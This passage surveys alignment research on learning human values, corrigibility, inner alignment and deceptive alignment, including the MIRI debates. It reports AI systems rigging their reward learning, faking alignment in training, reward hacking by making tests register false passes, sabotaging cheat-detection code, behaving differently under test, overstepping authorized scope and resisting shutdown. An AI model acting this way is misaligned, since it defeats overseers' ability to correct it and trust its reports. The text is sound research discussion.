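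Christiano reasoned that an AI can match an expert with only an accurate model of the expert's behaviour. Value inference is meant to let it do better, and for that it needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Even a perfectly accurate model does not identify them, because it reproduces the mistakes along with everything else. The model of human error therefore "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair", he wrote, and he doubted that writing one would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. A simple error model is enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational, but he did not expect it to be enough for designing a city or running a company. He also thought that progress in cognitive science might well show the question to be badly defined.

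### Aiming at approval instead

Christiano replied by proposing that a machine predict a person's approval rather than infer their values. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents* he describes an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Since a rating is behaviour, a machine can learn to predict it without separating Hugh's reward function from his planning.

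Judging an action also takes less knowledge than judging a whole future. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* gives the example of two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer can teach an AI to choose well without finding the diamond himself, because he only has to know which box is more likely to hold it, given the information the AI has.

Ratings can still lead to bad decisions if they record only which action is best, and not how much worse the others are. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh has the same preferences but gives 0 to a collapse and 0.995 to unnecessary caution, waiting has a slightly higher expected rating than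 crossing.

Christiano expected such an agent to fail more gently than one with a wrong goal. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly, and Hugh can notice and correct it. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), published the same month as the preferences paper, argued that an AI does not need an accurate model of human preferences to predict that people dislike being lied to or want a robot to stop when they press its off button. An AI that respects those wishes is corrigible, meaning that it helps people stay informed, correct its mistakes and keep control. It would also try to learn more about their other wishes, so early errors should shrink.

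However, this approval is what Hugh would give after long thought, and Christiano admitted that defining such reflection is a tricky philosophical problem. If the agent learns from real ratings, someone has to do the thinking, perhaps for a week at a time with help from existing AI systems. He also listed the danger that the agent might manipulate its raters, which some safety researchers considered reason enough to reject the design. The design avoids the theorem because it does not claim to recover the values behind the judgments, so it depends on how good the judgments are.

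In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) argued that a corrigible AI would still face the problem of working out human values. He imagined a valet to an ageing billionaire who wants to see the family photographs before dividing his money among his grandnephews. Putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top would be manipulation, and a fair selection would be better. The right choice is less clear if the billionaire claims to care only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and could get him to admit it. It is also less clear if the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, which he remembers wrongly. And if he wants to give to charity and asks what makes a charity good, almost any honest answer will shape his values. Armstrong concluded that an AI with this much influence must work out what people value before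 it can tell help from manipulation, and that corrigibility adds little once it has done so.

Christiano answered in the comments that he could ask the AI what it was trying to achieve. If it replied "to get you to believe X", he would tell it to stop, and if it lied, it would have to maintain an elaborate set of lies under further questions. Armstrong replied that truthful answers can mislead. The valet could say that he was helping his employer write his will, and this would not be a lie. Wei Dai, who often commented on Christiano's proposals, described an entirely honest AI with a skewed understanding of moral philosophy that persuades its user of something false by presenting arguments clearly. Christiano agreed that corrigibility does not solve this problem, but he considered it separate and less urgent, and compared it with the way schooling and changing jobs have altered people's values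 over the last few centuries.

The 2017 method suits Christiano's target better than it suits the older target, because a reward model can usefully predict people's choices whether or not those choices reveal a deeper utility function. The theorem matters when someone claims that the reward model has learned human values, or wants a system to make better decisions than its raters could recognize.

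### Agents that steer what they learn

The problem so far has been how to interpret a person's behaviour, taking that behaviour as fixed. But an agent that learns its reward while acting can also change the evidence it learns from. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues studied this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). Two of the four authors, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, had also worked on the 2017 preferences paper.

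Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever answer comes back. Being a banker is easier and pays a reward of 10, and being a doctor pays 1. Let *h* be a complete history of what the child does and hears. Under a policy π, the reward function that the child will end up with is, on average,

$$\bar{R}_\pi = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

The learning process is riggable if the child's policy can change this average. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the reward, so the child's actions can only reveal it.

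If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows this, the process is riggable, because the child can pick a career by picking a parent. The child will ask the mother even if doing so loses 1 point under either career, since 10 − 1 is still more than 1. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, and the child learns something by asking either of them. If each parent's answer is like an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the average is the same whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable, because the choice of parent decides the career when the parents disagree.

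Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a small grid with a parent on either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. They treated the mother's answer as correct. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. Until it asked, its reward was an even mixture of the rewards for the two careers, so it went straight for the money and scored 4.9 under that mixture. Under the correct reward it scored −0.1, while an agent that went for the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent walked over to ask her before taking the money, which wasted 0.4 points.

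The proposed remedy is to define the reward by a counterfactual. Suppose an agent maximizes whatever reward someone writes down and puts in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can tamper with this by writing the message itself. If it instead maximizes the reward the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering, because its own message is no evidence of what the person would have written. In the grid, agents built this way learned the correct behaviour.

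Armstrong and colleagues wrote that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a safe one requires its designers to settle a great deal in advance and to define terms such as "parent" and "asking" for the machine. Settling so much in advance conflicts with Christiano and colleagues' advice to continue feedback throughout training.

The conflict is smaller for RLHF as developers usually practise it. The agents in the paper plan ahead and judge outcomes by the reward function they will have learned by the end. A policy trained only on the current reward model's scores gets no extra reward for influencing a later reward model. The pitfall becomes serious if a system understands that its conversations with people will shape its future training and cares about the result.

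### Feedback about feedback

Abram Demski of MIRI questioned whether there is a fixed set of values to find. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), he took correct behaviour as the target, in the loose sense of what people mean by "should". He described norms as the product of a complex negotiation between humans, which need not maximize anything. His follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, starts from the premise that no perfect loss function is available to optimize.

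Demski wanted a system to learn from people's feedback and also to learn from people how to interpret it. The rater in the earlier example could then say, "I tend to overrate long summaries, so discount that", and the system would reinterpret her past choices. This would let her supply a normative assumption that the Bradley–Terry formula has no term for. But her remark is behaviour too, and the system needs a way to decide how far to trust it. More levels of feedback let people correct the system's starting assumptions, but it still has to start with some. Demski offered a research agenda, which his *Pointing at Normativity* sequence continued for several years.

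### Raters who disagree

The objection became more concrete once RLHF was standard practice. Developers pool comparisons from many people and fit a single reward model to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this procedure combines the preferences of disagreeing raters by a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

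Suppose that 55% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and 45% rank them Y, Z, X. Raters compare every pair equally often. X beats each of the other answers 55% of the time, for a total of 1.10. Y beats X 45% of the time and Z every time, for a total of 1.45. Z's total is 0.45. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce these totals. With Y set at 0, X scores about −0.53 and Z about −1.52. The reward model therefore predicts that 37% of raters prefer X to Y, although 55% do. If the developers leave out Z, which no rater ranks first, the model scores X above Y.

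Y may be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and nearly half the raters rank X last. But the comparisons do not show that a Borda count is the right way to settle the disagreement. That rule is part of the formula, and its result depends on which answers the developers happened to include. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of the same 37%. The arithmetic is the same for one person whose answers vary with mood or circumstances that the data do not record.

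Casper, Davies and colleagues listed a broader set of problems in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), separating those that developers could fix within RLHF from those that better data cannot remove. In the second group, they include the problem that one reward function cannot represent a society of people who want different things. This supports the narrower claim that comparisons leave something undetermined, but it does not show that the undetermined part is usually large. On many questions, people agree enough that any reasonable voting rule would give the same answer.

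### Whether human text fills the gap

The most promising reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that language models get normative assumptions from the text they train on. People often write about one another's wants and mistakes, such as when someone bought a car on impulse and regretted it, or meant to be kind and was clumsy. A network that predicts such writing well has to separate wants from mistakes in roughly the way the writers do. Christiano had allowed for this possibility in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, where he contrasted machines that share all our concepts, so that a programmer can define approval in plain language, with machines that share only the primitive concepts of mathematics. He expected real systems to fall in between. Training on text has moved them much closer to the first kind.

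Strictly speaking, the theorem still applies here. Writing is behaviour, and a network that predicts it perfectly has learned the policy π, which the theorem takes as given. Treating people's remarks about their mistakes as mostly true is itself a normative assumption, though a short one that few people would reject. The conjecture that the right explanation needs a great deal of extra information also matters much less in practice if a network has already stored that information and its trainers only have to identify it.

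Armstrong and Mindermann had an answer to part of this. They warned against relying on people's assessments of their own rationality, because those assessments change with culture, personal history and even the order of the questions. A network trained on text has learned many such assessments, so its trainers still have to choose among them.

Ordinary comparisons are also a poor way to point a model to human values. A language model can explain why someone might enjoy flattery and be worse off for it, but the standard formula treats each choice of a flattering answer as evidence that people value flattery. Sharma and colleagues' results on sycophancy are what one would expect if reward models learn from these choices and make little use of that understanding. Asking a model what the rater would endorse on reflection uses the understanding more directly, and is closer to Christiano's approval-directed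 agent than to the 2017 method.

Text is also least helpful where people have not yet formed a judgment. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong put this problem at "the very center" of preventing disaster from AI. Recognizing a car painted a slightly different colour is easy, he said, because there is only one sensible way to extend the concept. But after a drastic change in how an AI understands the world, it may be really unclear how to extend a human concept.

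## The view that specifying the goal is the smaller problem

Armstrong asked what a machine should learn about human values. By the early 2020s, some theorists at MIRI thought that even a perfect answer would leave most of the danger. Training changes a network according to how its outputs score, and they saw no reason to expect the network to adopt whatever the score measures as its goal. If they were right, a flawless reward model would reduce the danger much less than earlier critics had assumed.

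Soares had made this point in 2017 with his example of natural selection. In 2019, it became a research topic with its own vocabulary.

### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguished what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, not because it searches for ways to do so. The paper reserved the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Image classifiers generally don't do this, but a network trained to play a game might if planning ahead is a good way to win.

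Training would then involve two optimizers. The training algorithm, or base optimizer, adjusts the network's weights to improve its performance on the base objective. The network, or mesa-optimizer, chooses actions by its own mesa-objective, which no programmer wrote. The outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match what the programmers intend, and the inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective. In an interview for AXRP (2021), Hubinger described the inner alignment gap as the difference between the loss function used in training and the objective the model learns to follow internally.

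In RLHF, the base objective is the reward model's score, usually with a KL penalty. The bias towards long summaries and the robot's false grasp were outer failures, because the reward was wrong. An inner failure would occur if a policy scored well on a correct reward model while pursuing something else that correlated with high scores in training.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Two objectives fit its training equally well:

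$$O_{base} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it reached a door} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad O_{alt} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it reached something red} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If someone then puts the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may go to a blue door or skilfully find its way to a red object.

Suppose the agent scores each object by adding a weight for being a door to a weight for being red, and chooses between two objects by the Bradley–Terry formula. Both weights start at zero. In training, every door is red and every red object is a door, so each correction raises both weights equally. When each weight reaches 3, a red door scores 6 and a blank wall scores 0, so the agent picks the door 99.8% of the time. But a blue door and a red vase both score 3, so it chooses between them at random.

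Now suppose the network registers colour twice as strongly as doors. The weight for redness grows twice as fast, and each unit of it counts double, so redness contributes 4.8 of the 6 points and being a door contributes 1.2. The agent now picks the vase 97% of the time. If the network instead registers doors twice as strongly as colour, the agent picks the blue door 97% of the time. All three agents earn the same reward in training. These agents are too simple to be mesa-optimizers, but they show how a correct reward can produce different preferences, depending on what the network already represents well. Mazes with blue doors would reveal the difference, if the trainers thought to include them.

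Hubinger and colleagues were especially worried about deceptive alignment, in which a network understands the base objective but pursues it only as a means to some other goal. Such a network might behave well in training so that training does not change its goal, then stop behaving well once it is deployed. In their glossary, they listed two forms of reliable alignment. A network can adopt the base objective as its own, or it can have a goal that points to whatever it believes the base objective to be. Understanding the base objective is not enough for either form, because a deceptive network may understand it just as accurately and use that understanding to avoid correction.

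They presented all this as a possibility to investigate. They wrote that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers were "very poorly understood", and that it might be possible to prevent mesa-optimizers from arising, which would make solving the inner problem unnecessary. They also called evolution an evocative analogy and did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. MIRI's later arguments relied on the analogy much more heavily.

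### Reward modeling under the new test

Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) applied the distinction to the main plans of the time. Hubinger, by then a research fellow at MIRI, complained that most of the literature had focused on outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment. He asked whether each plan handled both, whether a leading developer could feasibly carry it out, and whether the resulting system would be useful enough to compete.

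One of the eleven proposals was recursive reward modeling, in which trained agents help the user evaluate the next agent. Hubinger added a form of oversight that Leike and colleagues had left optional. A person, helped by the current model, estimates how likely the new model is to behave deceptively or catastrophically, and the new model is trained to lower that estimate as well as to raise the reward. Leike and colleagues had warned that people might struggle to give feedback on a policy's reasoning if the policy was hard to interpret.

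To assess outer alignment, Hubinger imagined the reward-modeling process continued to its limit, an endless tree of people consulting models that other people and models have trained. He called it "a very open question" whether this tree is aligned. Designers can at least control who is in a comparable tree made only of people, but the reward-modeling tree also contains trained models, any of which might be optimizing for something harmful.

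Hubinger thought inner alignment would depend mostly on the added oversight. If reward modeling produces deceptive models more often than imitation does, the overseer has a harder job and a less trustworthy assistant, but the job becomes easier if reward modeling produces models that are better at inspecting other models. He did not claim to know which was more likely.

He did see practical advantages in reward modeling. People only have to give feedback, which is easier to collect than demonstrations, and the system can find ideas that no human would have had and carry out long-term strategies. He noted that both abilities could also be dangerous. He still judged the approach incomplete, because accurate feedback would meet only half of his requirements.

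### Pressure from outside

In his March 2021 comments on Ajeya Cotra's draft, Yudkowsky gave the summarization work qualified approval and suggested that the difficulty lay in inner alignment. Cotra had written that Go doesn't really have an alignment problem, because the result of each game is an exact training signal that would keep working for a much larger model. Yudkowsky replied that an incorruptible signal solves some alignment problems but leaves others, "in particular inner alignment problems". Some ways of training a system to win at Go might produce a dangerous optimizer inside it. Cotra changed her sentence to say that Go has no *outer* alignment problem.

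This exchange shows how his objection differs from the earlier ones. Go has no raters to flatter and no human values to infer, and its score isn't a proxy for anything. He still saw a possible danger, because the score acts on the network only from outside. Nobody could read GPT-3's reasoning or choose what that reasoning was about, and he wrote that "we are all immediately dead" if superhuman systems were still so opaque.

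He therefore wanted better tools for reading networks, which he thought could at least provide some warning. Hubinger also wanted better tools, but he wanted to use them earlier. He argued that developers who face a model actively trying to fool their tools have already lost, so they should use the tools during training to avoid producing such a model. Cotra worried that selecting models that look good under the tools would favour models that fool them. Hubinger accepted the risk but considered it manageable, because a training algorithm is much worse at fooling the tools than a deceptive model is. A year later, Yudkowsky shared Cotra's worry, arguing that training against a detector of bad thoughts also favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

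### Items 16 to 19

Yudkowsky set out the argument most fully in *AGI Ruin* (2022). In item 16, he argued that training a system hard on an exact loss function does not create a representation of that function that the system keeps pursuing in new circumstances. His evidence was that natural selection optimized humans for one simple thing, spreading their genes, and humans don't pursue it. He described this as the only known case of an outer process producing general intelligence. He also believed there were deep theoretical reasons to expect the same result again, because the first high-scoring solutions a search finds will not be ones that aim for a high score.

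In item 17, he generalized this to any inner property. Developers can compute a loss on what a system does, but they have no systematic way to give it a chosen motive or to check that the motive is there. Good behaviour is weak evidence of the motive, because a misaligned system might behave well to fool them.

In item 18, Yudkowsky argued that the outcome would be fatal even if inner alignment succeeded and the system wanted what the reward signal measures. Because people produce the signal, a system can obtain a high reward by deceiving them, corrupting them or replacing them with something else that generates the signal. A signal from a person is therefore never a fully reliable record of whether an action was good, even without the raters' systematic errors, which item 20 discusses.

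Item 19 extends this from rewards to everything a system senses. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew how to use losses and sensory inputs to point a system at particular things in the world, rather than at simple functions of the data. If a system sees through a webcam, for example, no rule about the image guarantees that the people outside the frame are safe. Humans care about things beyond their senses, but he regarded this as an accident that nobody could reproduce on purpose.

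Items 16 and 17 concern inner alignment, while items 18 and 19 concern what a training signal can refer to. None of the four depends on human values being complicated. Yudkowsky makes this explicit in MIRI's revised edition of the list, where he says that he isn't asking for alignment with exact human values and would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought that even this low standard was beyond existing methods.

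He still believed that human values are complex, however. In item 24 he described two routes to safety. One is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection and can safely act without supervision. He considered this impossible on a first attempt because human values are too complicated to teach. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it even though its goals are imperfect. That route requires much less information about values, and his objections to it concern how training shapes a system.

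Soares made a related argument in two essays in the summer of 2022. He expected that a system's abilities would at some point generalize far beyond its training, letting it master fields such as physics, biological engineering and psychology. Abilities carry over well, he argued, because the same methods of reasoning work in many fields and mistakes have bad consequences, but he saw nothing comparable that would make good motives carry over. Behaviour that had looked aligned would then turn out to be shallow just as the system became dangerous. Soares called this the "sharp left turn" and again illustrated it with human evolution and the invention of contraception.

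In the second essay, he reviewed other researchers' plans and argued that most did not target this problem. On his account, better human feedback would not address it because feedback shapes behaviour only in situations before the turn.

### An old worry with a new rank

Much of this was in print before 2019. In 2015 and 2017, Soares warned that a system could understand its operators' wishes and pursue something else, that it might seize its reward channel, and that contact with the world corrects a system's false beliefs but not its wrong goals. The last point reappears as item 21 of *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky objected to opacity in 2008, telling admirers of mysterious neural networks that not knowing how your AI works is a bad thing. He also wrote on Arbital about "optimization daemons", an earlier name for optimizers that arise inside a search. Hubinger and colleagues cited that work and proposed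 their own terms, partly because they thought the old name made networks sound too human.

Researchers outside MIRI had also noticed the problem. In 2018, Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that performs a task could contain such a daemon, and Leike and colleagues listed the gap between reward and result among their five obstacles.

Between 2017 and 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares changed which problem they treated as more important. In February 2017, Yudkowsky still stressed that nobody had an algorithm that turns observations of people into their values. In a talk that year, Soares treated two tasks as critical: designing the value learning process and connecting it to the part of the system that chooses actions. By 2022, both men were writing mainly about the second task. Matthew Barnett later asked whether their focus had shifted because language models had made the first task easier.

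Yudkowsky gave a different explanation in November 2021, when he asked people to stop describing any one of his points as his main argument. He said he addressed whatever each person found hard to accept. Years earlier that had been whether intelligence was compatible with any goal, while more recent critics had other doubts. This is plausible, so a change in what he emphasized need not mean he had changed his mind. But it does not fully explain the shift, because his list of difficulties, written for a general audience, gave inner alignment a prominent place.

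### Pope's objections

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, answered Yudkowsky in March 2023 after hearing him on a podcast. He mainly disputed the comparison with evolution. He argued that evolution could shape people's values only indirectly, by altering the genes that build a brain's learning process and reward circuits. Each person's values then developed over a lifetime. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have attached a desire to it. Pope compared instilling values this way to steering a plane to a particular airport by choosing the shape of its fuselage before take-off.

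Training a network differs on both counts, because it changes the weights that produce the network's decisions, and a network trained on human text already has concepts of what people value. Pope later made the same criticism of the argument for a sharp left turn, which he said relied on evolution having built a much faster learning process inside humans.

The standard rule for reinforcement learning helps to show what he meant. After the system takes an action *a* in situation *s* and receives a reward *R*, training changes the weights θ by

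$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where η is a small step size and π is the policy's probability of that action. A positive reward strengthens whatever inside the network made the action likely. So it is a little misleading to describe feedback as pressure on the outside of a box, since the correction reaches every weight that contributed.

Yudkowsky had cited people's taste for ice cream as an example of a goal that went wrong in a new environment. Pope replied that people come to like ice cream because eating it activates reward circuits, which makes them more inclined to eat it again. The lesson he drew for AI was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He added that this isn't easy when the reward is a learned function whose exact form nobody knows.

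One critic asked whether Pope's advice amounted to telling developers to use the correct reward function. Others pointed out that ice cream did not exist in the ancestral environment, and that an AI could likewise discover an appealing bad action only after training had ended. The update rule partly supports them, because an action that never occurs in training contributes nothing to the update. What the system does when that action first becomes possible therefore depends on how rewards for other actions have shaped it. Pope's advice works for behaviour that trainers see, but the inner alignment worry is mostly about behaviour they haven't seen yet.

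His argument about concepts is stronger. In the maze example, the reward mostly reinforced the feature that the network already represented strongly. Ancestral humans had no representation of genetic fitness, whereas a language model has detailed representations of honesty, kindness and obedience. It also has representations of flattery and of passing tests, which can fit the same rewards. Evolution is therefore good evidence that optimizing for a correct objective can fail to instill it, but poor evidence of how often this will happen in networks trained on text.

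Another critic of *AGI Ruin* argued that evolution isn't the only relevant case, since every person's values also emerge from a reward system in the brain but aren't a desire for its signals. This has happened billions of times, usually producing values that other people can live with. Alex Turner, whose views are similar to Pope's, objected to splitting alignment into an outer and an inner part because he thought this turned one hard problem into two much harder ones. If an imperfect reward reliably produces decent motives, a trainer may need neither a reward that is safe to maximize nor a network that wants to maximize it.

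Yudkowsky did not answer Pope in detail. He said the post was long, asked for its strongest point, and suggested that critics respond to an item from *AGI Ruin* instead of an unrehearsed podcast.

### What training has produced since

A study Anthropic published in November 2025 bears directly on the dispute. The researchers first gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating worked. One trick was to make a program exit early in a way that the testing software recorded as a success. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It reasoned about hiding its goals and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

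Nobody had rewarded sabotage, so the reward had produced motives or habits much broader than anything it measured. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that training a model on a loss function does not by itself make the model pursue that function. The researchers then tried to fix the problem with ordinary RLHF. The good behavior generalized less widely than the bad behavior had. The model behaved well in conversations like those used for the feedback, but still misbehaved on longer tasks it carried out independently.

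Another remedy supports Pope's view. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Training rewarded the same actions as before, and only their apparent meaning had changed. This suggests that the model had drawn on the human idea that someone who breaks the rules is probably untrustworthy in other ways, and that trainers could influence which idea it drew on. It would be strange for purely alien drives to respond this way to a line of explanation. The setup was artificial in one respect, because the researchers had given the model the knowledge of how to cheat.

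Researchers have also found that some models behave differently when they appear to recognize a test, which makes good test results less reassuring.

OpenAI ran into a related problem. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The company evidently knew in outline what it wanted from the model but had not managed to train it to behave that way reliably. But it also found the fault in testing before release, as an ordinary engineering process should. Such a result doesn't show whether the training rewarded overstepping or the model generalized badly from sound rewards. Yudkowsky's argument was also about systems far more capable than their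 overseers, and this case does not test it at that level.

### The 2025 book and a reply

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes it, they claim that life on Earth will end if companies build AI smarter than humans at everything. They argue that training will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce high scores. Such an AI would most want a world containing almost nothing people value, and a superintelligent one would take over and create that world because it could. The quality of the reward matters little to this argument, because the strange drives would arise whatever the reward was.

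Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected that the book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence. That is a fair complaint about a prediction of certain death, but it doesn't identify a mistaken step in the book's argument.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who was speaking for himself, tried to find one in December 2025. He was unsure about the first premise. Models have learned human concepts, and developers have turned these models into reasonable assistants fairly easily. He thought that people who treat each disturbing incident as evidence of alien motives should also count the many uneventful conversations. But he had read some very odd reasoning that models produced in tests, and he found it plausible that their motives would turn out strange in some way.

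He objected mainly to the step from strange motives to disaster. He argued that strange motives imply only that an AI will behave strangely on some inputs outside its training, whereas disaster requires it to seek power on the inputs that matter. An image classifier can mistake a carefully altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus and still be reliable on ordinary photographs. He said the book's argument relies on an assumption from the older thesis that value is fragile, namely that the AI will rule the universe and so must have exactly the right values. But developers are mostly trying to build an AI that follows instructions safely and accepts correction.

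How much this helps depends on where the failures occur. A model that goes badly wrong on one input in a million will do so about a thousand times in a billion requests. The damage is limited if those failures are scattered among recipes and tax questions, but a very low average rate gives little protection if they occur in situations where the model could escape control. Under the hypothesis of deceptive alignment, failures would be concentrated in those situations, because a deceptive system waits for such an opportunity.

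Carlsmith's description also fits the old thesis better than it fits *AGI Ruin*. By then Yudkowsky had already given up on exact values, and he argued that correctable AI is very hard to build as well. He compared building it to training a system on arithmetic until it has learned the general rules, then trying to make it treat 222 + 222 as 555. Accepting shutdown would be a similar exception, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off.

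Carlsmith agreed that this tension is real for an AI that pursues long-term outcomes tenaciously and creatively, and that developers have to resolve it. But he did not accept that correctability is unnatural for intelligent systems in general. He said nobody had given an argument that small errors in training would destroy correctability, the way small errors in a ruler's values were supposed to destroy the future.

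## Whether language models showed that value specification was easier than expected

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Anyone could describe Mickey's flooded workshop to it and get the answer that Mickey would be unhappy. It gave sensible answers to most everyday ethical questions, and it usually did what users meant even when they worded a request badly. People began to ask whether Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger should become more hopeful about alignment.

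Matthew Barnett, then at the research institute Epoch, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that classical alignment theorists should accept that language models had shown value specification to be easier than they expected. The dispute that followed was partly about AI and partly about what MIRI had believed before language models worked.

### Barnett's argument

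Reduced to its steps, the argument is:

1. MIRI treated value specification as a hard problem in its own right, separate from the problem of making an AI pursue the result.
2. People can ask GPT-4 how good or bad an outcome is, and it answers about as well as an ordinary person.
3. Value specification has therefore proved easier than MIRI portrayed it, and MIRI's researchers should expect alignment to be somewhat easier too.

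Barnett wanted a function that a programmer can run on an outcome to get a judgment that roughly matches an ordinary person's. An AI that understands human values is not enough, because it might lie about them or stay silent. A developer can call GPT-4 from any program and get an answer.

A reader called Linch argued that if someone in 2000 had found a 100-line program that perfectly specified human values, it would have been important news, even though someone would still have had to build an AI that followed the program. Linch described GPT-4 as a much longer and less accurate version of that program, with about the moral understanding of a person at the 85th percentile. Barnett largely agreed, but later said he cared less about whether human values are simple than about having an easily obtained representation of them that developers can use in training.

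He opened the post by warning readers that he was not saying MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand human values. He also didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about those values, and he agreed that MIRI had always seen making an AI care about them as an additional difficulty. He thought even value specification was only on its way to being solved. He based his second premise on people's experience of using the model rather than on a formal test, and he said he might bet on how well models would do over the next few years.

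### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He distinguished getting human values into an AI's predictions from getting them into its preferences. In his view, a system that reasons well will learn to predict people, but this won't make it want what they want. The complexity of human values makes them harder to instil as preferences, because a developer can go wrong in many parts of a large and intricate goal. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need bearings but isn't impossible to build for lack of them.

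Yudkowsky admitted that he had not worded his old explanations to account for a system like GPT-4. He had not foreseen a system so good at predicting human text while still far from superintelligent, so he had not explained in advance why it wouldn't reassure him.

Barnett replied that, in the post, he had explicitly disavowed the claim Yudkowsky refuted. He guessed that Yudkowsky was responding to a stereotype based on weaker arguments other people had made over the years.

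Some readers doubted the distinction between predicting human preferences and having them. One asked how anybody knows that GPT-4 only predicts them. Another pointed out that in a system that acts only by writing text, predicting a helpful answer and giving one are nearly the same act, and that children also learn morals partly by predicting how others will react. A commenter closer to MIRI's view was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences, but thought the problem had always been to make a powerful AI care robustly, with no competing goals and under much stronger optimization. This version of the problem is easier to work with, since researchers can test for robustness without first agreeing on what it means for a network to care.

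Soares had trouble understanding Barnett's argument. After several attempts to restate it, he reached a version Barnett accepted, which was that human values had turned out to be easier to extract from human data than Soares once thought. Soares disagreed with Barnett about what needs to be extracted. GPT-4 can correctly answer what to do if Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. But the hard part of value specification, Soares wrote, is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and a system can't do that by answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does.

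Barnett thought this underrated GPT-4. He argued that if ordinary people can single out such concepts, GPT-4 nearly can too. He asked Soares to name something in this area that people can do but models could not do by, say, 2028.

Soares said that people can't directly describe what is worth wanting, but that careful people can do so indirectly, by describing a process for working it out. He didn't expect a model trained only on text up to 1990 to invent an indirect scheme of this kind if someone asked it what superintelligent machines should do. He added that this would only loosely test the ability he had in mind.

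He also conceded that if indirection works, value learning isn't all that hard, and he put choosing something worth optimizing at less than 20% of the alignment problem. But he would point the indirection at careful people rather than at a language model's representation of them, because small flaws in how the model reflects could grow into very different conclusions. By then, he and Barnett were fairly close on how much of the remaining difficulty lies in specification, but they still disagreed about whether MIRI had ever portrayed that share as larger.

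Bensinger granted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language before it could match people at science in general. This changed some of their forecasts. But it would make alignment look easier only if they had thought poor language skills were a big part of the problem, and he said nobody at MIRI had. He asked how, concretely, good language skills would help people handle a superintelligence that was, for example, eight years away.

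A commenter called Gallabytes suggested making systems reason in text that people can read. Yudkowsky agreed that language models gave a little hope of this kind, but he thought it was far outweighed by the bad news that developers were building AI out of opaque networks. He also thought people should want an AI to have low impact and accept correction. These aren't ordinary human values, and he said they were missing from the training text. Another reader objected that people do write about these ideas. MIRI's own researchers had published papers on them.

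### A short instruction and a long phone call

One reader summed up Barnett's position as a short piece of code that calls GPT and asks it what's good. If that code is an adequate goal, developers no longer need to write thousands of pages about human values into a machine. A critic answered that phoning a random stranger to ask what's good is an equally short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Someone else replied that the stranger is slower than the AI and knows less about its situation, whereas a language model inside the AI could share the AI's knowledge and examine every decision.

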